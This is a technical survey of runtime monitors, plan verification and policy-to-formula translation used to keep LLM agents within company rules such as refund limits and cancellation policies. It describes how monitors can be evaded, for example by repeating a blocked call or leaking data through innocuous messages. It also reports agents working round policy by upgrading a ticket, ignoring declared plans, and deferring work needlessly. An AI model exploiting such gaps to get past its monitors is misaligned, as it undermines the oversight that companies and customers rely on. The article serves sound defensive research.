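Here W means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. AgentLTL can apply a rule to each order, using the values in the record of calls.

AgentLTL can check such rules while the agent works. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and tests whether the result already breaks a rule. If the agent proposes a refund for order 1182 without having looked up the order, no later step can fix the violation, so AgentLTL can block the call. If the agent has issued a refund but not sent an email, it may still send one, so AgentLTL checks the email rule only when the run is over.

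It then scores the run. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the satisfied rules' share of the total weight. If Rule 3 has weight 3 and the email rule has weight 1, an agent that skips only the email scores 0.75.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, running each model 360 times in each of three settings. In the first, nothing intervened. In the second, "block-and-warn", AgentLTL stopped a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five models, most for the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. The third setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It gave the worst results for four models, because an agent can't correct its mistakes after the run has ended.

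These results support warning an agent before giving up on it. They don't show that a warning is enough for Rule 2, since a determined agent could get the $600 refund by asking twice, though agents in the experiments rarely insisted. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so the tests measured whether models follow a procedure, without the confusion that real customers add.

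The score can also help train a model. Elkoussy and Perez used it as the main part of the reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On kinds of procedure left out of training, the model's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 points.

### What a monitor cannot make happen

AgentLTL has to leave the email rule until the end for a reason that applies to any program that watches a run and can only stop it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which have the form "this must never happen". (The term is unrelated to the safety question about access matrices.)

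A monitor has access only to the steps so far and the next one. That is enough to enforce Rule 2. Once a customer has received $600, no later step can make the run acceptable, so the monitor has a definite last chance to step in, just before the third refund.

The rule "every refund must eventually lead to an email" is never definitely broken while the agent is running, because the agent could still send the email. A monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce this rule, since stopping the agent ensures that the email is never sent, and letting it continue allows it to do other things indefinitely.

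Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. Once the seller has taken the money, a monitor can forbid every action except providing the service. But the seller can still do nothing, and the customer then never gets the service.

A deadline makes a requirement enforceable only in some cases. "The agent must email the customer within five tool calls of a refund" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it. If the first four calls don't include the email, the monitor refuses any fifth call that isn't the email. The run may still end without the email, but the agent can't make a fifth call that breaks the rule. The same rule with a ten-minute deadline is also a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating the actions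 a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

The limit applies to monitors that can only stop actions. Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce any additional rules by telling the target about a violation, as FORGE does, instead of ending its run. A program that can add its own actions can enforce more rules. The simplest solution for the shop is to have ordinary software send a confirmation after every refund, so nobody has to rely on the agent to send it.

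Another of Schneider's limits applies to Rule 4. Suppose the agent emails an outsider the word "hello" if Lee has placed an order this week, and "goodbye" otherwise. Neither email contains customer data, but anyone who knows the code learns whether Lee placed an order. To recognise the leak, a monitor would have to know what the agent would have written if Lee's order history had been different, which a single run doesn't show. Schneider therefore concludes that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a ban on information flow.

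It can enforce a stricter rule instead. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This rule needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and allows sending only in the first. The shop's Datalog version of Rule 4 is somewhat less strict, because it blocks only emails that leave the company and depend on a lookup. It would stop both "hello" and "goodbye". It would also stop an email telling the customer when the shop opens, if the agent had looked up an order earlier in the conversation.

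A monitor that checks only the steps taken so far can enforce a rule perfectly and still leave a task half done. Suppose a customer returns three items worth $200 each, and the agent starts refunding them one by one. The monitor allows the first two refunds and refuses the third, so the customer has $400 and a half-finished return. The shop might have preferred to ask a supervisor about the full $600 before paying anything, but it would have needed to see the agent's whole plan in advance.

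## Checking a whole plan before it runs

Suppose the agent had written out a plan for that return before paying anything. The three items come from order 1182, and the plan has four steps:

1. Look up order 1182. The result includes the three prices, a, b and c.
2. Refund a.
3. Refund b.
4. Refund c.

The plan fixes the tools and their order, so the only unknowns are the values the tools will return. A checker has to determine whether any of those values would make the plan break a rule. This is much easier than determining what an agent might ever do with its tools, which no algorithm can do in every case. For a plan without loops, the problem can be written as a formula of fixed length with a variable for each unknown value.

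### Three refunds as a formula

Let t be the amount the customer has already received today. The shop's rules then impose these conditions on the plan:

- Rule 1: a < 500 ∧ b < 500 ∧ c < 500.
- Rule 2: t + a + b + c ≤ 500.
- Rule 3: the lookup comes before the refunds and is for the same order. The plan meets this condition whatever the lookup returns.
- Rule 4: the plan sends no email, so there is nothing to check.

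To test Rule 2, the solver looks for possible values that break its condition:

t ≥ 0 ∧ a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧ t + a + b + c > 500

This is satisfiable. One counterexample is t = 0 and a = b = c = 200, which is the $600 return that a check on each call stopped only after the agent had paid $400. The plan can also break Rule 1, for example if a = 900.

The customer's three items may in fact cost $20 each. The plan fails the check because it would pay out whatever prices the lookup returned. The agent can repair it by fetching t and adding a branch: if t + a + b + c ≤ 500, issue the refunds, and otherwise ask a supervisor. On the refund branch, the solver now has to satisfy

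t + a + b + c ≤ 500 ∧ t + a + b + c > 500

which is impossible. The new plan also obeys Rule 1 without a separate test. Since b and c are above zero and t isn't negative, a has to be below 500, and the same goes for b and c.

That argument relies on every price being positive. If the shop's database records a discount as an item with a negative price, the lookup could return 600, −50 and −50. The total is 500, so the plan would go ahead and refund $600 in one call. The plan doesn't show whether prices can be negative, so the checker needs a *tool contract*, a statement of what must hold before a tool is called (its *precondition*) and what will hold afterwards (its *postcondition*). Here the lookup's postcondition would be that all the prices are positive.

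Branches make the formula larger. Twenty yes/no branches in a row could give about a million paths through a plan. A solver doesn't have to try them one by one, but the work can still grow quickly. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that exhaustive checking becomes intractable as plans get longer and refer to more things.

### Loops and new plans

The agent could also write "for each item in the order, refund its price". The number of refunds then depends on the order, so no formula of fixed length covers every case. The checker could assume that no order has more than ten items, but then the result wouldn't cover larger orders. It could instead use a *loop invariant*, a condition that each round preserves, such as "the customer's total for the day is at most $500". If the total starts within that limit, and each round pays a refund only when the new total would also be within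 it, the condition holds after any number of rounds. Finding a suitable invariant is hard for complicated loops.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the loop instead. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection in which one language model writes the plan as a short program and another, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite state machine, and a *model checker* searches all the machine's possible runs for one that breaks a rule. After each round of a loop, the machine can either repeat the loop or leave it. This covers any number of rounds, but it also includes runs that the real program could never make, so CaMeLoT blocks some safe plans.

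It simplifies branches in the same way, by ignoring their conditions. The machine records facts such as "the agent has called the lookup tool" but not amounts, so this method suits Rule 3 much better than Rule 2.

An agent that changes its plan halfway through needs another check, because the first result applied only to the old plan. The new check must also account for what has already happened. If it started with t at zero, two successive plans that each refund $300 could both pass.

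### Soteria and the flight that may have left

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks branching plans and then monitors the agent as it works. During setup, a language model reads a company's policy and the descriptions of its tools, then drafts a contract for each tool and formulas for the policy's rules. People then correct the drafts. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks in the evaluation.

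When a customer makes a request, the agent writes a plan as a set of states joined by transitions. A transition can call a tool, and it can have a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the plan can take it. He and colleagues' example is a customer who wants to cancel a flight reservation. Two of the airline's rules are that the agent must first check that no flight on the reservation has been flown, and that the customer must have booked within the last 24 hours. The agent proposes this plan, slightly simplified here:

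```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)               go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)    go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                       go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                          go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)           go to DONE
```

Soteria works through the plan from the top. At each state it builds a *symbolic state*, a formula for everything it knows about the plan's variables at that point, whatever the tools return. Each tool call adds the tool's postcondition, and each guard adds its condition:

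| On arrival at | Soteria knows |
|---|---|
| CHECK_AGE | the postcondition of `Get-Resv` |
| CHECK_RULES | that, and the postcondition of `Hours-Diff` |
| DO_CANCEL | all of that, and hrs ≤ 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | all of that, and hrs > 24 |

If two branches lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". It then uses Dafny, a program verifier that runs Z3, to check three things.

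*Tool contracts.* Before each call, Soteria's symbolic state must imply the tool's precondition. At DO_CANCEL, for instance, that state must guarantee everything `Cancel-Resv` requires.

Progress requires that the plan can reach every state and never gets stuck in one. The guards hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24 cover every case. If the agent had written < 24 and > 24, neither guard would hold for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the plan would get stuck.

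*Policy.* For the proof only, Soteria keeps a log of the calls along each path, with their order, arguments and results. At every end state, the log must satisfy every rule. The rule about flown flights becomes:

> For every `Cancel-Resv` call, there is an earlier `No-Flown` call for the same reservation that returned true.

On the path to DONE, the log contains a `Cancel-Resv` call but no `No-Flown` call. Soteria therefore rejects the plan before calling any tool and reports the failed rule to the agent. To pass, the plan needs both a call to `No-Flown` and a branch that refuses the cancellation if that call returns false.

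Soteria also records which tools' results went into each variable. A rule can then require that a refund amount comes from the reservation's record and not from the model's imagination. (The fare plus $1,000 would also pass that test, because it still depends on the record.)

If a plan fails, the agent gets up to eight more attempts, and if none passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan. To make plans more likely to pass, He and colleagues give the agent a library of *sub-plans*, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding. Soteria verifies these in advance, and a larger plan can then call them like tools. In an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. Soteria fully verified the plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

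The larger plan's proof uses only each sub-plan's contract, not the calls inside it. That makes the proof shorter, but it could miss a problem with a running total. If the shop had a sub-plan that refunds up to $300, a plan that used it twice could break Rule 2, and the proof could miss this unless the contract included the amount paid.

### What the monitor contributed

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks came from τ²-bench, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that need many tool calls. With Soteria, no model broke any of the formulas on any task. Four alternatives, including no guardrail at all, each left violations on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the models, had these results:

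| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

It would be easy to credit the proofs for the lack of violations, but they did little to prevent them. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. "Success" here means completing the task without a violation:

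| | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone cut the violations from 13 to 10 for one model and from 27 to 24 for the other. The counts fell to zero with the monitor, which checks each proposed call against the formulas and the calls so far, much as FORGE does, and blocks any call that would break a rule.

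The agent sees the verified plan but doesn't have to follow it, which is probably why the proofs prevented so few violations. With sub-plans, Soteria could verify almost every plan for GPT-5.4-mini, but 12 violations remained until He and colleagues added the monitor.

The table has no row for a monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan adds to the monitor. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, an existing monitor, for which He and colleagues translated the same rules. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had only three retries in these runs. AgentSpec still allowed about four violations per run.

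The plan seems to matter much more for Opus. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed for a retail request and then handed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, but in all of them with Soteria. However, the unguarded scores may be unusually low. Palumbo and colleagues' retail agents completed 86.3% of their tasks without FORGE, compared with 53.5% for Opus 4.6 in this test. Where they could, He and colleagues also set the models to low reasoning effort, so a model with more time to think might get some of the plan's benefit without it.

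### What 100% conformance means

He and colleagues count violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works correctly will have zero violations of any rule it can enforce by blocking calls. That result is good evidence that the software works, but it doesn't show that the agents followed the airline's policy as its staff would understand it. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

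In one example from He and colleagues, a reservation didn't qualify for cancellation, so an unguarded agent first upgraded the ticket to business class, which does qualify. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but nothing in their 24 airline formulas seems to rule it out. The formulas would apparently accept the cancellation if the agent upgraded the ticket, looked the reservation up again and confirmed that no flight had been flown.

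The monitor can't enforce a rule about a later step by blocking calls, so the results for those rules are less circular. On Toolathlon, an agent has to read a file back after writing or editing it, and with Soteria the agents always did. But only two of the 98 formulas require a later step. The agents may also have had fewer chances to break these rules, since Gemini wrote 281 files without a guardrail and 62 with Soteria.

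Whether Soteria helped on Toolathlon depends on how much these rules matter. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, 5 of them without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 8. That is three more usable tasks for a company that would have to discard any work that broke a rule, but five fewer for one that cares only about the finished work and doesn't mind if the agent never read a file back.

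### Letting the solver choose the calls

Soteria checks the calls in a plan that an agent has written. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the solver choose the calls, and uses this to build tests for agents, not to check live plans. A language model uses a company's manual to write a list of checks that a correct run should pass. Separately, it writes a model of the tools that specifies when each may run and what it changes. Z3 then looks for runs that pass the checks but break the tool model, or that obey the tool model but fail a check. Each such run points to a possible mistake in either the checks or the tool model.

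The formula has a copy of every variable for each step. In Anand and colleagues' example, a company may send a warehouse worker to fetch an item only if the item is in stock. For each step *i*, this gives

toolᵢ = assign_picker ⇒ (in_stockᵢ ∧ picker_assignedᵢ₊₁)

and every variable that the tool doesn't change keeps its value in step *i* + 1. The shop could track a customer's refunds in the same way:

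toolᵢ = refund ⇒ totalᵢ₊₁ = totalᵢ + amountᵢ

If Rule 1 were the only limit, the solver could find two refunds of $300 without anybody proposing a plan that contained them.

Anand and colleagues limit the search to 16 steps because solving takes much longer with more. A search with such a limit can miss violations that take more steps. If the shop capped each refund at $30, 16 refunds would total at most $480 and the solver would find no violation, but a seventeenth could bring the total to $510, which is over the shop's limit.

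The language model generated 703 test cases, and 285 of them passed the automatic checks and a final review by the researchers. The reviewers found no case in which the model had made the same mistake in both drafts, a kind of mistake the solver would have missed.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) checks simpler plans, such as a week's appointments or the steps for cooking a dinner. A language model writes the plan and translates it into the input language of PRISM, a model checker. It also translates the user's rules into temporal logic. PRISM then reports any rules the plan breaks. The language model gets three attempts. In a study, 12 participants rated the plans and the system more highly with these features than without them. But VeriPlan's plans are straight lists of steps, so they can't include a conditional step such as "refund the items if the total is at most $500,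 and otherwise ask a supervisor". PRISM also checks only the translation of the plan, which may contain mistakes.

In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room, one at a time. One of them can't be left alone with either of the others. After several plans fail, the user relaxes a rule. But this is the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, which can be solved without relaxing the rule. The counsellor takes the difficult relative first and later brings that person back on one of the return trips. VeriPlan can reject a bad plan, but three rejections don't show that no good plan exists. A solver that chose the steps itself, as in MANTRA, could find the seven-trip solution.

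### What tools promise to leave alone

A proof about a plan can be worthless if a tool's contract leaves something out. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025), which proposes that agents should "generate, verify, then execute", includes an example. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent proposes a single call, `delete_file("*.txt")`, because it is shorter than two. Under the tool's contract, every file that matches the pattern will be gone afterwards, which meets the user's goal that the two files are gone. The plan therefore passes the check, and the user loses every text file.

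Meijer's remedy is a *frame condition*, which states what a tool leaves unchanged, in this case the files that don't match the pattern. The user's goal needs a frame condition too, because deleting every text file still achieves the goal as stated. If the goal also requires that no other file changes, the plan fails the check. Likewise, the contract for the shop's refund tool should state that the tool pays the amount once and doesn't, for instance, cancel the rest of the order.

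Soteria checks each tool's result against the contract while the agent works, and stops the run if the result breaks it, since Soteria's proof may no longer hold. But this check covers only what the tool returns, so a faulty refund tool that paid twice and returned one confirmation number would pass.

Language models can also perform steps within a plan, such as deciding whether a customer's photo shows a damaged parcel. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which checks agents' workflows in advance, assumes that every such step can satisfy its postcondition. Soteria makes the same assumption in its proofs and then tests the output. Testing works for a postcondition like "at least one flight, with enough seats for everyone", but no simple test can tell whether the parcel in the photo is damaged. In that case, the proof covers only what the agent does with the model's answer.

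### Advance checks and per-call checks

An advance check can stop a plan, such as the $600 return, before the agent does anything hard to undo. It can also save effort. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, an agent investigates a security alert and then disconnects a computer, an action that requires the incident response team's approval. If the plan has no step for getting approval, checking each call separately would reveal the omission only at the end of the investigation.

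Checking a plan in advance works well for rules that require a later step. A monitor that can only block calls can't make an agent send the email that should follow a refund, but a checker can reject any plan that has a refund without an email after it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for handling security alerts, including one that opens an incident ticket and never closes it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each call, caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express, so the result illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often it matters. Verification also ensures only that the plan includes the required step, which can still fail if, for example, the email server is down.

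A verified plan can also help an agent recover when the monitor blocks a call. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps and removes branches that earlier results have ruled out. A monitor alone can explain why it blocked the call, but it can't show the agent a verified way to finish the task.

The cost of planning depends on how often the agent plans. Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where each task needed only one plan, the average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. The proof for each new plan also starts with an empty log. For Rule 3, this causes at worst an unnecessary second lookup. For Rule 2, the proof would leave out refunds from earlier plans, and the monitor would have to catch the excess. He and colleagues' tests didn't cover this problem, because none of their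 formulas adds up amounts across calls.

Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies in advance. The other six depend on facts that are available only when the agent makes a call, such as who can read a shared file.

All these benefits depend on the agent following its plan, and agents often don't. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write plans and then left them free to act. The agents carried out the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. For plans of more than ten steps, the share was below a third in every case. Reminders seem to help. In *From Plan to Action*, a study of 21,120 runs by programming agents, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the plan every five steps made agents depart from it less and improved the results.

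The surest solution is to let ordinary software carry out the plan. CaMeL does this, so the program that CaMeLoT checks is the program that runs. Because the model that writes the plan never reads untrusted text, a malicious email can't add a tool call, although it can still change a value the program uses, such as an address. Soteria has a strict mode that allows only the calls in a fully verified plan, which makes the agent less flexible. If a customer cancelling one reservation also asks about another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup because it isn't in the plan.

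Even an agent that follows its plan exactly can break Rule 2 if the facts change while the plan runs. Suppose the agent finds that a customer has received nothing today and starts refunding three items worth $150 each. Before it finishes, an employee refunds the same customer $100 through the accounting system. The planned $450 was within the limit when the agent took the refund branch, but the day's total will now be $550. The gateway could check the current total before each payment, but that would again leave the customer with a half-finished return. Or it could reserve the full $450 against the customer's limit before the first payment, as a hotel does with a guest's credit card. This would work only if the accounting system also counted the reserved amount toward the limit.

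## Translating written company rules into formulas

AWS permission policies are written in a formal language, and AWS already has an engine that runs them, so Barnett and colleagues could check their formulas against the engine on about 1,500 test cases. An airline's cancellation policy is a few pages of English that no engine runs. The closest thing to a correct answer is what the airline's staff would decide, if they agree. If someone mistranslates a sentence into a formula, a computer may have no reference answers to check it against.

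Amazon's Access Analyzer shows customers findings, so they don't have to write a specification. This approach doesn't help a gateway enforce a company rule that nobody has turned into a policy. A language model drafted Soteria's formulas, but people had to correct them by hand. Several other teams have since measured how such translations go wrong.

### A permission that forbids nothing

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) reports that it took four attempts to turn the 1,242-word airline policy from τ²-bench into constraints for Z3.

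1. A language model wrote the constraints directly. They contained syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.
2. The model received Z3's error messages and repaired its work. The result ran, but it was only 50 to 60 lines long and left out many essential rules.
3. Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover about 95% of the policy. Many of the rules were still too weak.
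4. The team gave the same tool extra instructions, then reviewed and corrected its output by hand. They defined missing variables, converted timestamps, and repaired weak rules that they found by running the benchmark.

They used the fourth version in their experiments. Since they also used the benchmark to find the weak rules, their results on it are probably better than they would be on a new policy.

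The cancellation rule shows what "too weak" means. A customer may cancel a flight within 24 hours of booking, which the tool in the third attempt translated as an "if … then" formula:

recent ⇒ allowed

If the customer booked three days ago, `recent` is false, so the formula holds whatever value `allowed` has, and the solver can set `allowed` to true. The rule is *under-constrained* because no condition in it makes `allowed` false, so it lets customers cancel however long ago they booked.

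A human reader adds "and not otherwise" without noticing. The airline's policy lists four grounds for cancelling: the customer booked within 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. The missing half of the rule is

allowed ⇒ (recent ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ business ∨ insured)

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns an airline's cancellation policy into rules for a gateway. The policy lists four grounds on which customers can cancel, and the compiled rule blocks a cancellation if none of them holds. The paper calls this rule the contrapositive of the airline's sentence, but it is the inverse, which doesn't follow logically from that sentence. The contrapositive of "if the booking is recent, cancellation is allowed" is "if cancellation is not allowed, the booking is not recent", which doesn't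 forbid cancelling an old booking. The rule is still right, but only because the airline meant its list to be complete.

If the requirements don't make clear whether a list of allowed cases is complete, AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues, sends the question to a reviewer before it writes any policy.

### Some assignment or every assignment

An under-constrained rule is dangerous only with certain questions to the solver. Before each tool call, the checker by Winston and colleagues combines the rules R with the known facts F and asks whether the call could be allowed:

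R ∧ F ∧ allowed

If this is satisfiable, the call goes ahead. So the check permits a call if *some* assignment of values to the unknowns satisfies the rules. A stricter check would require permission under *every* assignment. It would look for a case in which the rules hold and the call is not allowed,

R ∧ F ∧ ¬allowed

and permit the call only if there is none. Here is how the two checks treat a cancellation:

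| Rules | Known facts | Some assignment | Every assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| recent ⇒ allowed | Booked an hour ago | permit | permit |
| recent ⇒ allowed | Booked three days ago | permit | refuse |
| Both halves of the rule | Booked three days ago, insurance unknown, no other ground | permit | refuse |
| Both halves of the rule | Booked three days ago, no ground at all | refuse | refuse |

The stricter check works like default deny. If the translator forgets the second half of the rule, the airline still doesn't have to accept late cancellations. If nobody has looked up the customer's insurance, the agent has to do so before it can cancel.

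The stricter check also has drawbacks. If the rules only forbid things, nothing in them makes `allowed` true in every case, so the check refuses every call. If the facts contradict the rules, no assignment satisfies both, so the solver can't find a case in which the call is not allowed, and the check permits the call. Anyone who uses it should first make sure that the rules and the facts are consistent.

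Amazon has a tool that translates written company rules into formulas, mainly to check a chatbot's answers about a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and the results below come from a later version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues. The tool first checks whether the premises contradict the policy and, if they do, returns "Impossible". It labels an answer "Valid" only if the answer follows from the policy in every case. If the answer is right in some cases and wrong in others, the tool labels it "Satisfiable", and the solver gives an example of each.

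In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot replies that it isn't. The obvious calculation supports the chatbot:

(37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = 35.75

But visitors can also buy credits, each worth a dollar, for 60 cents. Using credits caps the discount at 25%, which raises the fee to $38.125. If the senior covers $15 of that with credits that cost $9, the total is

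(9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = 35.34

and the senior can get in. The solver found both cases, so the tool labelled the chatbot's answer "Satisfiable". Two Claude models, asked to judge the same answer, wrongly accepted it as valid. A check that required only *some* assignment would have accepted it as well.

### Where the facts come from

Winston and colleagues tested their checker on the 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The checker reduced the share of invalid write calls (those that change something) from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct write calls. It completed about as many tasks as it did without the checker and was more consistent when it repeated them.

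A solver doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but 29% of the calls were still invalid. Some rules may have remained too weak, some calls may have obeyed the policy without being what the customer needed, and the solver may have had the wrong facts. The results don't separate these causes. The facts come from a second language model, GPT-4o, which extracts them from the conversation and the call's arguments. If a customer writes "I booked yesterday" and GPT-4o records the booking as less than 24 hours old, the solver will correctly apply the rule to a fact that may be false.

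NOMOS extracts the facts with ordinary code that reads only tool results and the user's own messages, not the agent's claims. An injected command therefore can't get a payment approved by making the agent write that the customer agreed to it.

### Defects that a program can find

In NOMOS, a language model reads the policy one clause at a time. For each clause, it picks a condition from a fixed list and chooses which tools the condition applies to. It does this five times. A program then checks every candidate rule without using a solver or a language model, and afterward the compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produced.

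One clause in the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two tools that find a customer by email address or by name and postcode, which are the only way to authenticate anyone, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The program found the problem by comparing the tools that the rule blocks with the tools that can lift the block, and it exempted any tool in both groups from the rule.

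Yu and colleagues counted these defects among the candidate rules:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation before merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for a step that no tool can perform | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
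| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The program repaired or rejected these candidates. After it merged the duplicates from the five runs, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate experiment without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could never work. A much larger model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model doesn't remove the need for checks.

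Yu and colleagues then ran a small open model, gemma-4-26B, with and without the finished rules. They counted violations with separate rules they had written by hand, which avoids the circularity in Soteria's evaluation.

| | Write calls that broke the policy, without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

With NOMOS, the airline agent broke fewer rules partly because it made fewer write calls (116, compared with 353 without it), but it completed at least as many tasks. The retail agent made almost as many write calls with NOMOS as without it, and its task success barely changed.

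### Is a solver necessary?

Yu and colleagues argue that a translated policy needs no solver or theorem prover, because their program only has to compare lists of names and finishes in milliseconds. That is convincing for the defects in the table, but the hard logic is still in the code that people wrote for each condition in the fixed list of 34, including the one that decides whether a cancellation is ineligible. The language model never has to work out how the four grounds fit together, but the people who wrote the code could have got this wrong, and comparing names won't reveal their mistakes.

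The program also examines one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules, each of which blocks the tool needed to lift the other. The file loaded without errors or warnings, although an agent could never use either tool. A search through the states an agent can reach, like the one by Dougherty and colleagues, would find this deadlock.

Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with Progent, which has a language model write a new policy for each task. They ran both on AgentDojo's banking tasks with gemma as the agent:

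| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

With only 16 tasks, the difference in completed tasks between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance. The difference in successful attacks had more to do with where the rules came from than with solvers. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 12 occurred when the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the recipient. A policy based on that request can't specify the right account. NOMOS had a standing rule that the agent may pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. The rule stopped the attacks, but it also blocked a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

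AgentDojo doesn't come with a written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for the bank. They revised it after it interfered with ordinary tasks, and this revision gave NOMOS an advantage. On AgentDojo's office-messaging tasks, a similar policy stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often require the agent to message a person or open a link that it has only just read about.

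### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

A rule can pass all these checks and still reverse the policy's meaning. One clause in a telecoms policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. The rule passes because its condition and tool exist and its arguments match.

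Yu and colleagues found the mistake by testing the rule on recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. Such a test is an easy way to find a rule that blocks normal work, if the company has records of an agent doing the work properly.

Replay is less useful when a rule is only slightly too broad. The airline's policy states that customers can't modify basic economy flights, but another clause lets them upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocks both changes. The corresponding rule that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand does too, and when they compared the two sets, the handwritten rules agreed with all 228 airline refusals. Two translations can agree because they share the same misreading. Yu and colleagues noticed the error only after another language model, which had the full policy, flagged some refusals and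 they checked the transcripts.

Exceptions are another common source of trouble. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers make payments in business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also have been approved, but managers can skip that condition if they send the request from the company's own network. Let *h* mean that it is during business hours, *a* that the invoice is approved, and *n* that the request comes from the network. The requirement is

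h ∧ (a ∨ n)

It seems natural to write the exception as a separate `permit` rule, but that gives

(h ∧ a) ∨ n

and now a manager on the corporate network can issue payments at midnight. The policy is valid Cedar, each rule can apply, and the rules don't contradict each other. AgentCore's drafting loop, which looks for invalid, vacuous and all-permitting policies, would presumably accept it. A solver would find the midnight payment immediately if it had the correct formula to compare the policy with. But anyone who had the correct formula could have used it as the policy.

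Zhou and colleagues tested how often frontier models make such mistakes. For each of 375 requirements, they had a set of checks that a correct policy must pass:

| | Valid Cedar | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |

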